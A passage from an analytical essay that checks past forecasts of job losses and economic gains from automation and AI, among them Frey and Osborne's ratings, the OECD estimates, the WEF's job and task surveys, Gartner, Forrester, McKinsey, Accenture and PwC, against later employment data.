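OECD researchers Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) also treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which were still difficult or impossible to automate. They estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk on average across countries, and 10% in the United States.

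Coelli and Borland doubt that most of the gap between 9% and 47% arises because the task-based method captures real differences between workers in the same occupation, which is the usual explanation. The survey covers a fixed set of tasks and its data separates only 39 broad groups of occupations, so it misses many differences between the occupations inside a group. This may partly explain the lower estimate. Suppose a group contains two occupations of equal size, which Frey and Osborne rated 0.95 and 0.35. If the survey data doesn't distinguish them, the model gives workers in both a probability of about 0.65, and nobody crosses a 0.7 cut-off. The occupation-based method would have put half of them at high risk.

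Frey and Osborne have a different objection. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they argue that counting the tasks a machine can do in a job will always make some jobs look safer than they are, because engineers often automate a job by redesigning the work around the machine. Engineers replaced lamplighters by putting up electric lights and later controlling them from substations, without building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. This is a good argument against treating 9% as a ceiling, but it doesn't support 47%, since the Oxford workshop also judged occupations by their existing tasks.

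All three percentages are exposure estimates, so employment data can't show which was right, but it can show what happened to the jobs each method classified as at risk.

### The level: most high-risk jobs are still there

Coelli and Borland estimate that US employment in Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% in the five years to 2018. Employment of personal care aides, one of those occupations, nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

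*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) used the OECD's task-based measure to sort jobs by risk and tracked employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in every country, and jobs at high risk grew by 6%. According to the OECD's policy brief on the study, countries with a larger share of jobs at risk in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards. This is weak evidence that risk is harmless, because a country's total employment also depends on its population and the depth of its last recession, but it is strong evidence against using the ratings to forecast which countries would lose jobs.

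In a 2022 article published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel compared the headline version of the 47% figure with how fast occupations normally shrink. An occupation that loses a quarter of its jobs each decade is 44% smaller after two decades. Between 1999 and 2018, only 101 of the 669 occupations that Handel could follow shrank that fast, and they held 9% of all jobs in 1999. The 81 occupations that lost more than 45% of their jobs shed 4.4 million, or 3.8% of the 1999 total. Many of these occupations, such as word processors, file clerks, telephone operators and sewing machine operators, began declining well before modern AI. To match the headline, losses on this scale would have to spread to nearly half the workforce.

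Handel's comparison tests the newspapers' reading of the 47%, which has so far failed by a wide margin.

The first clear fall in high-risk employment appears in data that covers the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations lost 3% of their jobs on average between 2019 and 2024, which is far short of mass disappearance. The paper's sample is also unusual, though that matters more for the ranking of occupations.

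### The ranking: roughly right, but not new

In the 21 countries that Georgieff and Milanez studied, employment grew by 18% in low-risk jobs and 6% in high-risk jobs. Workers with little education were already concentrated in high-risk occupations in 2012 and became more concentrated there afterwards. Their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other workers, largely because there were fewer of them by the end. Marrison, summarizing the study, writes that automation had worsened the prospects of skilled agricultural workers, clerical support workers, and metal and machinery workers.

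That twelve-point gap shows that the measure put jobs in roughly the right order. But clerical and machine work had been declining for decades, so any list with those jobs near the top would have done well. Finding out whether the Oxford ratings add anything new requires comparing their accuracy with that of the older classification.

Coelli and Borland ran that contest with data on 701 US occupations. They tried to explain the percentage change in each occupation's employment from 2013 to 2018, and gave larger occupations more weight. With only the rating in the equation, they got:

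growth = 13.0 − 6.6 × rating

An occupation rated 0.1 would grow by about 12.4%, and one rated 0.9 by about 7.1%. Frey and Osborne implied a relation in this direction, and one this strong would be unlikely to appear by chance. But the rating explains only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

Coelli and Borland then added the older classification, which has four types: routine or non-routine, and cognitive or manual. Non-routine cognitive work, such as management and the professions, is the starting point, and the other types add to or subtract from it:

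growth = 12.6 − 2.7 × rating − 9.0 (if routine cognitive) + 0.4 (if routine manual) + 1.3 (if non-routine manual)

If an office clerk and a technical specialist both have a rating of 0.9, the equation gives about 1% growth for the clerk, whose work is routine, and about 10% for the specialist, whose work isn't. The type of work makes a large difference, and the small effect of the rating could easily be chance. The table below shows how much each version explains. The p-value is the probability of finding a relation at least this strong if none existed.

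| What the equation includes | Effect of raising the rating from 0 to 1 | p-value of the rating | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | −6.6 points | 0.006 | 2.4% |
| Rating and four job types | −2.7 points | 0.345 | 8.4% |
| Four job types only | | | 8.2% |
| Rating and an index of routine work (666 occupations) | −1.6 points | 0.704 | 5.4% |
| Index of routine work only (666 occupations) | | | 5.3% |

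Adding the rating to the four job types raises the share explained only from 8.2% to 8.4%. Over the longer period from 2010 to 2018, including the job types changes the rating's effect from negative to positive 1.9 points. This result is the main reason to think the ratings added no information beyond the job types.

This result is too weak to show that the ratings are useless. The standard error on the −2.7 is 2.85, so the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from about −8 points to about +3. The ratings and the job types also overlap heavily. Frey and Osborne put 81% of routine cognitive employment at high risk, against 12% of non-routine cognitive employment, so the regression has limited ability to separate the two. It tests the part of the ratings that was new in 2013, the claim that particular non-routine jobs were now in danger. Five years of data show no sign of that, but they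 can't rule out a modest effect.

Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, checked two published measures of vulnerability to future automation against how automated jobs already were, rather than against employment. They used 1,505 expert reports on 832 US job types from 1999 to 2019. Together with pay and employment, the measures explained about 15% of the variation in reported automation. But 25 ordinary job features from O\*NET explained about 55%, and the vulnerability measures added little to that. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, as it already did in 1950s factories.

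Measures meant to identify jobs threatened by new technology had mostly picked out jobs that older technology had already changed. Scholl and Hanson also found that a rise in a job's automation did not predict a change in its pay or employment. If so, even a perfect forecast of automation might not have shown what would happen to jobs.

In a blog post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson points out a weakness in their data. The average reported level of automation did not change in twenty years, but the experts may have raised their standard for "highly automated" as machines improved. In a note added in May 2025, he reports that five more years of data changed the results little.

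Broady and colleagues provide the newest test of Frey and Osborne's ranking, and at first sight the results count against it. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by 3% in high-risk occupations but by 6% in moderate-risk ones (rated from 0.3 to 0.7), and it rose by 8% in low-risk ones.

The choice of sample explains much of this. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft had used 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot to build an index of how well AI can help with each occupation's work. Broady and colleagues took the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest, and could match 70 of the 80 to Oxford ratings. Their sample contains telephone operators and dredge operators but leaves out the large part of the labour market with scores in between. They also averaged the occupations without weighting them by size, so a tiny occupation counts as much as customer service.

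One occupation, models, distorts the high-risk average. Frey and Osborne rated it 0.98, but its employment rose by 131%. Employment in the other 35 high-risk occupations fell by about 6% on average, the same as in the moderate group. The low-risk group still did clearly better than the other two. This two-way split is cruder than Frey and Osborne's ranking, but it agrees with the results from the 21 countries.

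### The occupations everyone cited

Writers on automation usually made their case with a few vivid examples, such as truck drivers, radiologists and telemarketers. Handel collected 27 occupations that widely cited works had used this way, and together they make up about a fifth of US employment. He compared their growth from 2008 to 2018 with the BLS forecasts for those years. These forecasts are a useful benchmark for the risk ratings because they give an amount and a date for each occupation, which the ratings do not.

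| Occupation | BLS forecast, 2008 to 2018 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Laborers and material movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Surgeons | +17.0% | −30.0% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All the cited occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
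| All US jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% |

The BLS forecast for the group as a whole was almost exactly right because very large errors for individual occupations cancelled out. The BLS also expected these occupations to grow more slowly than the economy, but they grew slightly faster because the economy added far fewer jobs than the BLS had forecast.

For the 26 occupations with complete data in Handel's figures, the BLS forecasts missed by 14.7 percentage points on average. A naive forecaster who gave every occupation the BLS's 10.1% figure for all jobs would have missed by 18.4 points. The BLS's skill score is therefore 1 − 14.7/18.4, or 0.20, a modest improvement on the naive forecast. The BLS correctly expected programmers, journalists and telemarketers to lose jobs, but all three occupations shrank several times faster than it forecast. Those errors are consistent with Frey and Osborne's earlier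 complaint that BLS projections lag behind technology, though the figures don't establish what caused the declines.

Occupations often shrank for reasons other than AI. BLS researchers attribute most of the fall in telemarketing to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and most of the decline in programmers to employers moving the work abroad. Telemarketing is therefore weaker support for Frey and Osborne's estimates than it looks. They rated the job 0.99, and in Broady and colleagues' data its employment fell another 51% between 2019 and 2024. But the rating was supposed to measure what machines could do, and much of the decline before 2018 happened because people stopped answering the phone.

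**Truck drivers** are the clearest miss. The 2013 paper predicted that machines would soon take over truck driving, but the United States had 160,000 more heavy truck drivers in 2018 than in 2008. Some estimates of the jobs at risk also used the wrong category, one of three million workers that includes delivery and sales drivers. The heavy truck category has about 1.7 million, and some of those people drive cement mixers and other vehicles that never make the long motorway journeys best suited to self-driving.

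Forklifts are a similar case. Frey and Osborne called them "imminently automatable" and rated their operators 0.93. Operator employment was flat from 2008 to 2018, then rose 28% from 2019 to 2024. Online shopping is a likely reason for the rise. If the number of warehouses grows, total employment can grow even if each warehouse needs fewer people. The ratings leave out this effect by design.

The predictions about **radiologists** came from other forecasters, since the Oxford workshop had labelled physicians and surgeons as not automatable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was very pessimistic about radiology jobs over the next five to ten years. An article in a leading radiology journal went further and suggested that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology". American Medical Association figures show 36,493 radiologists treating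 patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all physicians had been slipping slowly since 2010, from 4.55% to 4.26%. Handel concluded that rapid replacement was unlikely, but his figures end two years before the five-year mark, so they show only that the number of radiologists had not begun to fall by 2019.

### What Frey and Osborne say now

Frey and Osborne's main defence is that they estimated the potential for automation and did not predict how many jobs would be lost, so the level test does not count against them. They can also point out that the second decade runs until 2033 and that employers can take a long time to adopt a technology that already works.

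The delay is a weaker defence of the ranking, because they expected the highest-rated occupations to be automated first. In the first decade those occupations did somewhat worse than the others, by about as much as you would expect from how routine their work was.

The 2013 paper also contains a forecast that is much easier to score than the 47%, because it concerns the limits of machines over a stated period. Frey and Osborne wrote that occupations involving complex perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence were "unlikely to be substituted by computer capital over the next decade or two". Part of their evidence was that chatbots kept failing to pass for human in an annual competition. They also used joke-making as an example of creative work, and said that a computer would need a store of knowledge comparable to a person's to make a subtle joke.

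They returned to the question in a 2023 article, after the release of ChatGPT, and conceded a good deal. On social tasks, they wrote that AI might replace people in many virtual settings, and that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be automated". On creative tasks, they accepted that AI could recombine existing ideas well enough to produce scripts, songs and designs. They listed journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects among the occupations they had once rated low-risk.

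The 2013 paper's discussion of software engineers has aged far better than their low risk rating, which the model calculated from scores such as originality. The paper said that their work "may soon largely be computerisable", and described algorithms that would learn from large databases of code to write programs to order.

Frey and Osborne nevertheless concluded in 2023 that the three bottlenecks would hold "for the foreseeable future" unless there were major breakthroughs. They gave these reasons:

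- Language models have no bodies, so people who build trust face to face keep an advantage.
- The models invent facts, which makes firms reluctant to trust them with long-standing customers.
- They combine old ideas and do not make conceptual leaps. They might write another Batman plot, but not *The Seventh Seal*.
- Mistakes in the physical world can be fatal, which keeps AI out of high-stakes work such as driving.

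When Frey and Osborne revisited their estimates, they did not publish new ratings or a new percentage. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear, but for most writing and design work they forecast more competition instead of fewer jobs. They compared this to Uber, which made it easy for people who didn't know a city to drive a taxi there. Frey's group and Thor Berger had found that taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived.

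Part of the argument wrongly assumed that language models might already be near their limit because training data and money were running short. In a 2026 review, Broady and colleagues report that AI developers have held back models because they are so powerful, and that software developers at Spotify mostly review code written by AI. They conclude that advances since 2017 have narrowed all three bottlenecks. They cite a test of emotional intelligence on which several models scored 82%, against 56% for people, and a 2024 experiment in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as jokes written by humans. Eleven years before that experiment, Frey and Osborne had given joke-writing as an example of a task that is hard to automate.

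The forecast about creative and social tasks was therefore wrong about what machines can do, at least for work done on a screen, but it has been more accurate about employment. From 2019 to 2024, the number of editors fell by 1% and of journalists by 6%, while the number of writers and authors rose by 4%. Frey and Osborne had rated all three below 0.07. The number of interpreters and translators, whom they rated 0.38, fell by 9% after growing by almost half in the decade to 2018. In the 38 occupations that Broady and colleagues matched from the top of the Copilot index, employment rose by 4% over the same five years, from 8.3 million to 8.6 million, though it fell slightly in 2024.

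## Scoring the counts of jobs lost and tasks automated

The Oxford ratings had no total and no firm date. Other forecasters gave both, but most of them counted something that no statistical office measures. The forecast with the best record to check it against concerns tasks rather than jobs. Large employers overestimated the share of their work that machines would do.

### The World Economic Forum's job counts

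The WEF surveys large employers every two or three years and converts their answers into counts of jobs, in millions. The table shows the counts from the first four surveys.

| Edition | Period | Covers | Lost (millions) | Created (millions) | Net (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 to 2020 | 15 economies | 7.1 | 2 | −5.1 |
| 2018 | 2018 to 2022 | Large firms outside agriculture | 75 | 133 | +58 |
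| 2020 | 2020 to 2025 | 15 industries in 26 economies | 85 | 97 | +12 |
| 2023 | 2023 to 2027 | 673 million employees | 83 | 69 | −14 |

The expected job losses grew tenfold between the first two editions. A change in how the WEF counted is a likelier cause than a change in how well businesses understood technology. In its 2018 press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025*, the WEF attributed its rosier outlook to businesses understanding the opportunities of technology much better. That might explain why they expected to create more jobs, but not why they expected to lose ten times as many.

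The World Economic Forum's 2016 forecast of 7.1 million jobs lost is a total of net losses, although newspapers treated it as a gross count. The Forum charted the expected change in each of twelve job families, such as sales or construction. The headline totals are the sums of these changes, a gain of 2.02 million across the six growing families and a loss of 7.17 million across the six shrinking ones. Gains and losses within a family had therefore already cancelled out. If banks cut 500,000 clerks while hospitals hired 300,000, office work would show a loss of 200,000.

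This makes the forecast easier to score, because statistical offices count people by occupation. Two thirds of the expected losses were in office and administrative work, and clerical workers' prospects did worsen, at least in the 21 countries that OECD researchers followed to 2019. The forecast by industry looks worse. In *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), the WEF expected healthcare to suffer the most. Gartner expected demand for healthcare jobs to keep growing through 2019, which fits much better with the United States, where the number of personal care aides nearly doubled.

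The 2018 numbers came from 313 companies with more than 15 million employees. Together they expected to cut 984,000 jobs and add 1.74 million by 2022. The WEF then scaled the answers up:

- 75 million ÷ 0.984 million ≈ 76
- 133 million ÷ 1.74 million ≈ 76

Every job in the survey therefore stands for about 76 in the headline. A footnote in *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* describes the scaling. The WEF took the shares of growing and shrinking roles at the surveyed companies and applied them to employment figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. It used the ILO's estimate of non-agricultural employment for 2018 and its projection for 2022, and kept only the portion that works for large firms. The result depends on these assumptions:

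- The 313 companies, which the WEF reached through its own members and regional partners, plan in the same way as other large firms.
- Executives' plans for the next four years turn into actual jobs.
- Large firms keep the same share of employment.
- Total employment grows as the ILO projected.

The last assumption probably accounts for most of the good news. The companies expected growing roles to rise from 16% to 27% of their workforce and shrinking roles to fall from 31% to 21%. That is 11 points up and 10 points down, a net gain of one point, which is hard to reconcile with 58 million net new jobs. The published figures do fit together if large firms employed about 960 million people in 2018 and about 1,060 million in 2022:

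- lost: 31% of 960 million − 21% of 1,060 million ≈ 75 million
- created: 27% of 1,060 million − 16% of 960 million ≈ 133 million

If the workforce had stayed at 960 million, the same shares would give 96 million jobs lost and 106 million created, a net gain of 10 million. The WEF rounded its shares, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that most of the 58 million was ordinary employment growth and had little to do with how companies planned to use machines.

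The 2020 edition has the same feature. In *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, employers expected shrinking roles to fall by 6.4 percentage points as a share of their workforce and emerging roles to rise by 5.7. That is a small net loss on its own, but the report's headline was a net gain of 12 million jobs.

In 2018 the World Economic Forum (WEF) called its figures of 75 and 133 million "one set of estimates" out of a range, and asked readers to treat them with caution because they covered only part of the world's employment. The survey left out small and medium-sized firms and informal work, which is common in poor countries. The WEF also gave two versions of where the jobs were. According to its press release, it had scaled the answers up to large firms in the 20 economies surveyed, but in the report it referred to large firms worldwide.

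### Why no official statistic matches a count of jobs lost to technology

Ordinary employment statistics don't record why a job ended, so they can't show whether machines displaced 75 million jobs. A bank that closes 100 teller posts and opens 100 adviser posts reports the same total as before. Some agencies also publish gross figures, which count jobs gained at expanding workplaces separately from jobs lost at shrinking ones, but these don't record the cause either.

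The decline of telemarketing showed that assigning a cause is hard even with hindsight. Employers can also shrink their workforce without anyone losing a job, by leaving posts empty, and a count of eliminated jobs may miss this. Gartner (2025) told companies that AI "is not about job loss" and, in the same passage, advised technology chiefs to restrain new hiring.

A scorer can at least compare the net forecasts with total employment. In 2016 the WEF expected a net gain in only five of its 15 economies: the ASEAN group of South-East Asian countries, Mexico, the United Kingdom, the United States and Turkey. It expected a net loss in the others, including Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Australia, but all five of these countries had higher employment in 2019 than in 2015. The pandemic makes 2020 itself a poor year for a test.

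The WEF could reply that it forecast only the effect of disruptive changes, and that other forces outweighed them. Gartner could make this defence with some justification, because it counted only the effect of AI. The defence is weaker for the WEF, because its survey covered much more than technology and so leaves few other forces to blame.

A better defence of the WEF's forecast is that the predicted loss was small. The 15 economies had 65% of the world's workforce, or roughly two billion people, so a net loss of 5.1 million over five years is about a quarter of 1%. Population growth and the business cycle change employment by much more than that. Rising employment in Germany or Japan is evidence against the direction of the WEF's forecast for those countries, but it cannot show how large the error was. Gartner forecast half a million net new jobs in 2020, which is less than 0.02% of the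 world's jobs and too few for any employment total to confirm or refute.

Thomas Frey's forecast is the only one in MIT Technology Review's table for 2022 or earlier that is large enough to check against world employment totals. If a billion jobs had gone by 2022, the loss would show in those totals unless employers had created almost a billion others in the same few years. In *The Future of Jobs Report 2023*, the WEF described tight labour markets in rich countries and unemployment somewhat above its pre-pandemic level in poorer ones, conditions very different from those we would expect after a change on that scale.

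The pandemic also prevents a fair test of the WEF's own forecast for 2022. In 2023 the WEF found that employment was still below its 2019 level in hotels and restaurants, manufacturing, retail, transport, and media and entertainment. Lockdowns explain much of this decline. They hit restaurants hard, whereas the WEF had expected job losses from 2018 to 2022 among data entry, payroll, accounting and bank clerks.

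### The main score: how much work machines do

In 2018 the WEF began a second series that can be checked, because the WEF later asked employers the same question again. It asked companies how the time spent on each type of task was divided between staff and machines, including software. The companies estimated that machines did 29% of the work in 2018, and expected that share to reach 42% by 2022 and more than half by 2025. Newspapers reported the 2025 figure as 52%.

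| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022, 52% by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | Not comparable | |

The outcome for 2022 comes from the 2023 edition, for which the WEF collected answers in 2022 and 2023. The forecast was 42% and the outcome 34%, an error of 8 points. The "no change" baseline of 29% was off by 5 points. The skill score is therefore 1 − 8/5, or −0.6, so assuming no change would have been more accurate than the executives' forecast.

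A small survey error could have turned the score from positive to negative. The forecast and the baseline would have tied at an outcome of 35.5%, halfway between 29% and 42%. An outcome of 36% would have given a small positive score, and a survey of a few hundred companies could easily be wrong by two points. The error of 8 points is more reliable. The executives correctly predicted that the share would rise, but it rose by 5 points, not the 13 they expected.

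The 2020 forecast was no more accurate in its first years. If the share of tasks automated had risen steadily from 33% in 2020 to the forecast 47% in 2025, it would have been about 41% in 2023. It was 34%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by one point. In its 2023 press release, the World Economic Forum acknowledged that employers saw tasks as no more automated than three years earlier.

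The WEF suggested that employers' expectations were high in 2020 because they answered during lockdowns, when many were moving work online. But the companies surveyed in 2018, before COVID-19, had even higher expectations. The WEF also suggested that machines had been helping people with tasks without taking the tasks over. Neither explanation changes the score, although the second would matter to anyone using the forecast to predict job losses.

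By 2023 employers had cut their forecast to 42% by 2027. In 2018 they had expected to reach that level by 2022, so they still expected the same level of automation, but five years later.

The WEF attributed its forecast of 75 million lost jobs to the changing division of labour between people and machines, so these results also help in judging that forecast. Machines' share of work rose by 5 of the expected 13 points. If job losses had kept in proportion, about 29 million jobs would have gone instead of 75 million. This is only a rough guide, since companies can automate tasks without cutting jobs, but it is the closest available substitute for a count of the jobs actually lost.

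### How the 2025 edition changed the measure

Just as the forecasts for 2025 came due, the WEF's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* replaced the two-way split of tasks between people and machines with three categories. Employers estimated that people did 47% of tasks mainly alone, technology did 22% mainly alone, and people and technology did 30% together.

Whether the old forecasts came true depends on how the scorer counts that 30%. The table shows the machines' share under each way of counting it, and each forecast's skill score against a baseline of "no change" from the year it was made.

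| Joint tasks counted as machine work | Machines' share in 2025 | Skill of the 2018 forecast (52%) | Skill of the 2020 forecast (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Half | 37% | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| All | 52% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The 2018 forecast was exactly right if every joint task counts as automated. But someone who uses a spreadsheet still does part of the task, and the older surveys asked how the time was divided. Counting half of each joint task as automated comes closest to the old question, though the real split could be far from even. On that count, the 2018 forecast was 15 points too high and the 2020 forecast was 10 points too high.

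A share of 37% would continue the slow rise from 34%. The 22% figure leaves out the contribution machines make to joint tasks, so it does not mean that people took work back from machines between 2023 and 2025. The forecast of 42% by 2027 will be just as hard to score unless the WEF repeats its old question. Employers expect the three categories to be nearly equal by 2030.

### Employers' opinion on both sides

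An obvious objection to this score is that it compares one opinion with another. Executives guessed in 2018 what their companies would automate, and executives guessed in 2023 what had been automated. Nobody measured how much work machines were doing. A personnel chief at a company with 50,000 staff may have little idea what share of its working hours software has taken over.

The wording of the question adds to the problem because it mixes up what machines could do with what they already do. According to the 2023 user guide, the World Economic Forum asked what proportion of time spent on a task "cannot be automated" and is therefore spent by people. Some companies may have estimated how much of the work could be automated, while others reported how much was already automated in their own offices.

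The forecast still fails despite this objection. If executives always overstate the share by a similar amount, the error cancels out of the change between the two readings. The World Economic Forum also presented the survey as valuable because it reflected what companies knew of their own plans, and called the findings "reasonable forecasts" based on companies' actions and investment decisions. Companies' later reports of what they did are a fair test of that claim, although an independent measurement would be better.

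A change in the sample is a more serious problem. The 2018 survey covered 313 companies with an average of about 48,000 employees each, while the 2023 survey covered 803 with an average of about 14,000. The number of industry groups rose from 12 to 27 and the number of economies from 20 to 45. If smaller companies automate less, adding them would have lowered the 2023 figure, and the original companies may have automated more than 34% of tasks. To settle this, the WEF would need to publish results for companies that answered both surveys.

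Some evidence suggests that employers did fall behind their plans. In 2018, 85% of companies said they were likely to expand their use of big-data analytics by 2022. In 2023, more than 75% were still looking to adopt big data, cloud computing and AI within the next five years. Some of them must have been planning further expansion, but the pattern also fits companies that intend to automate and keep putting it off.

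The score therefore supports only the conclusion that executives at large companies expected their own companies to automate faster than they later thought had happened. It doesn't show how much work machines actually did in 2022.

### Gartner's moving date and Forrester's missing originals

Gartner published no method in its 2017 press release, so outsiders cannot check how it reached its numbers for 2020. In 2017 it also forecast that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated from 2020, with two million net new jobs in 2025. It has since moved the date of that turning point.

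In November 2025, Gartner said AI's effect on the world's jobs would be neutral through 2026 and positive by 2028. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) again gave 2028 as the year when AI would begin to create more jobs than it eliminates. If that is right, the 2017 forecast that this would happen in 2020 was wrong.

Gartner's dates are harder to defend than the size of its forecast. If AI had been creating more jobs than it eliminated since 2020, it could not begin to do so in 2028. On size, two million jobs are less than 0.1% of the world's total, which an analyst could reasonably call "neutral".

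The same 2017 press release contained two forecasts for 2022 that attracted less attention. Gartner expected one in five workers doing mostly non-routine tasks to "rely on AI to do a job". This forecast has a date and a quantity, but "rely" could mean anything from using a spam filter to being unable to work without the software. Gartner also expected that retailers' efforts to replace sales staff with AI would fail through 2022, while cashiers' jobs would be disrupted. A scorer would have to define failure and disruption before checking the outcomes, because choosing the definitions afterwards could produce either verdict.

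MIT Technology Review calculated three of the four **Forrester** entries, so those three can't count as Forrester's forecasts. The four entries are 13.9 million US jobs lost by 2018, 9.1 million by 2021, 24.2 million by 2025 and 24.7 million by 2027. A running total of losses cannot fall from 13.9 million to 9.1 million, so the numbers must measure different things or start from different years, and they can't be read as one path.

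The 2018 entry is the easiest to judge. After counting the 3.1 million jobs created, it implies that technology eliminated a net 10.8 million US jobs, about 7% of the total. US employment grew that year, so for the entry to be right, other influences on hiring would together have had to add more than 10.8 million jobs. The number is almost certainly wrong, but the error comes from the magazine's conversion or from Futurism's reading of it as a forecast for that single year.

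Forrester did publish the forecast for 2027, which implies a net loss of 9.8 million US jobs and has a year to run. Other influences on employment partly obscure the result, as they do for the WEF's 2016 forecast, but a loss of 6% of all US jobs would be much easier to detect than the WEF's quarter of 1%.

### The forecasts for 2030, partly due

McKinsey published its job scenarios at the end of 2017, so about nine of the thirteen years to 2030 have passed. If displacement had proceeded evenly, the midpoint scenario of 400 million jobs by 2030 would imply about 280 million displaced by now. The fastest scenario of 800 million would imply about 550 million, and the slowest scenario of 10 million would imply about 7 million.

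No statistics count these jobs either, but the WEF's task series allows a rough comparison. McKinsey's midpoint of 400 million is about 13% of the world's three billion jobs, or one percentage point a year, and its fastest scenario is about two points a year. Employers reported that the machines' share of work at large companies rose by five points from 2018 to 2023, or one point a year. That is close to McKinsey's midpoint and well below its fastest scenario.

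The comparison probably makes the midpoint look more accurate than it is, since large companies tend to automate earlier than the small firms, farms and informal businesses where much of the world works. A machine can also take over some of a person's tasks without displacing the person. McKinsey didn't assume an even pace, though, and adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up, so a low count in 2026 would not rule out the midpoint for 2030. Data from before 2023 are also little help in judging the AI systems that companies have bought since.

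In 2023, after the arrival of generative AI, McKinsey estimated that machines could be doing half of today's work activities by about 2045, roughly a decade earlier than it had previously estimated. It based the change mainly on what the new systems could do. The same year, the WEF's respondents looked back at what they had automated and moved their forecasts to later dates.

PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, expected automation to come in three waves. The WEF summarised them in its 2018 report:

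| Wave | Due by | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and data | Early 2020s | Simple calculations and analysis of structured data, as in financial services |
| Clerical support and warehouses | Late 2020s | Interactive help with office work and decisions; robots moving objects in controlled spaces |
| Physical work and problem-solving | Mid-2030s | Manual work and decisions in changing surroundings, as in transport and construction |

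The first wave of automation should have arrived by now, and employers' answers suggest that it came more slowly than they had expected. In 2018 they estimated that machines did 46% of their information and data processing and searching, and they expected that share to reach 62% by 2022. In 2023 they expected machines to do 65% of information and data processing by 2027, only three percentage points more than they had expected for 2022, though the two categories may not match exactly.

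The case that PwC's second wave arrived early is stronger. ChatGPT was giving office workers interactive help with writing and decisions at the end of 2022, several years before the forecast date of the late 2020s. The WEF's summary of the forecast gives no share of tasks or jobs for that date, so only the timing can be judged, and the result depends on whether the wave arrives when the technology works or when most employers use it.

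PwC expected that by the mid-2030s machines would be able to do nearly 40% of the manual tasks in the most affected jobs, but only about 15% of the tasks that need social skills. In the 2023 survey, however, employers lowered their expectations for the automation of physical work and raised them for reasoning, communicating and coordinating.

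## Scoring the forecasts of economic growth from AI

Forecasts of economic growth from AI should be easier to check than forecasts of job losses, because every statistical office measures output but none counts the jobs lost to automation. However, AI is only one of many things that change output, and none of the three most quoted forecasts is due before 2030.

The wording of each forecast affects how to score it. Accenture (2016) announced that AI "could double annual economic growth rates by 2035" in 12 rich economies. PwC (2017) announced that world output "will be 14% higher in 2030" because of AI, a gain of $15.7 trillion. Seven months later, PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), the technical report behind that number, described the gain as "up to 14%". In September 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute wrote that AI had the potential to add about $13 trillion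 by 2030, or 1.2 percentage points of growth a year.

Only PwC's "will" is plainly a forecast. "Up to 14%" rules out nothing except a larger gain, so no disappointing result could contradict it.

### Accenture: AI as an extra workforce

To produce Accenture's forecast in *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, Purdy and Daugherty treated labour as a range of tasks that either a person or a machine can do. To estimate the share that machines could do, they started from Frey and Osborne's ratings and assumed that employers would achieve half of the technical potential for automation by 2035. They adjusted the result for each country's readiness to absorb new technology, and assumed that total employment would not change in the long run. They adapted their growth model from one by Robin Hanson, the economist who later found no automation revolution in twenty years of US job data.

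About nine tenths of the forecast US gain comes from counting AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital, in effect an extra workforce. Economists usually treat a new technology as raising total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. When Purdy and Daugherty modelled AI this way, they forecast that it would add $897 billion to US output in 2035, or 3.8%. When they counted it as a new factor of production, the gain rose to $8.3 trillion, or 35%.

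Even with the extra workforce, US growth rises from 2.6% to 4.6% a year, which is less than double. Japan's more than triples, from 0.8% to 2.7%.

### PwC: better products as well as cheaper ones

PwC's estimate has more parts:

1. PwC's economists measured how productivity had moved with technology between 1997 and 2015. They had no data on AI, so they used the stock of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery per worker. In the United States, 1% more of this stock went with 0.51% higher productivity.
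2. They assumed that machines would take over every job that PwC's earlier study rated more than 70% likely to be automated by 2030, and that firms would spend part of the saved wages on AI.
3. Experts scored nearly 300 uses of AI from 1 to 5 on how far they would personalise products, improve quality and save customers time. PwC converted the scores into value for consumers. For personalisation it used survey evidence that people would pay about 25% more for a tailored product.
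4. A model of the world economy turned these inputs into output. In the model, higher profits attract new firms, whose competition lowers prices and raises demand.

The second step turns an exposure estimate into a forecast, since PwC's job study drew on the Oxford ratings.

Better products account for $9.1 trillion of the $15.7 trillion and higher productivity for the other $6.6 trillion, so the larger part has the least data behind it. When PwC tested some of its assumptions, cutting the effect of product quality by 35% lowered the total only to $15.2 trillion. Delaying the 2030 level of adoption until 2040 lowered it to $11.2 trillion, which PwC called the minimum across its scenarios. But PwC did not vary the 70% rule, the link between technology and productivity, or the value of personalisation, so the true range is wider.

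### McKinsey: a slow start and a late rush

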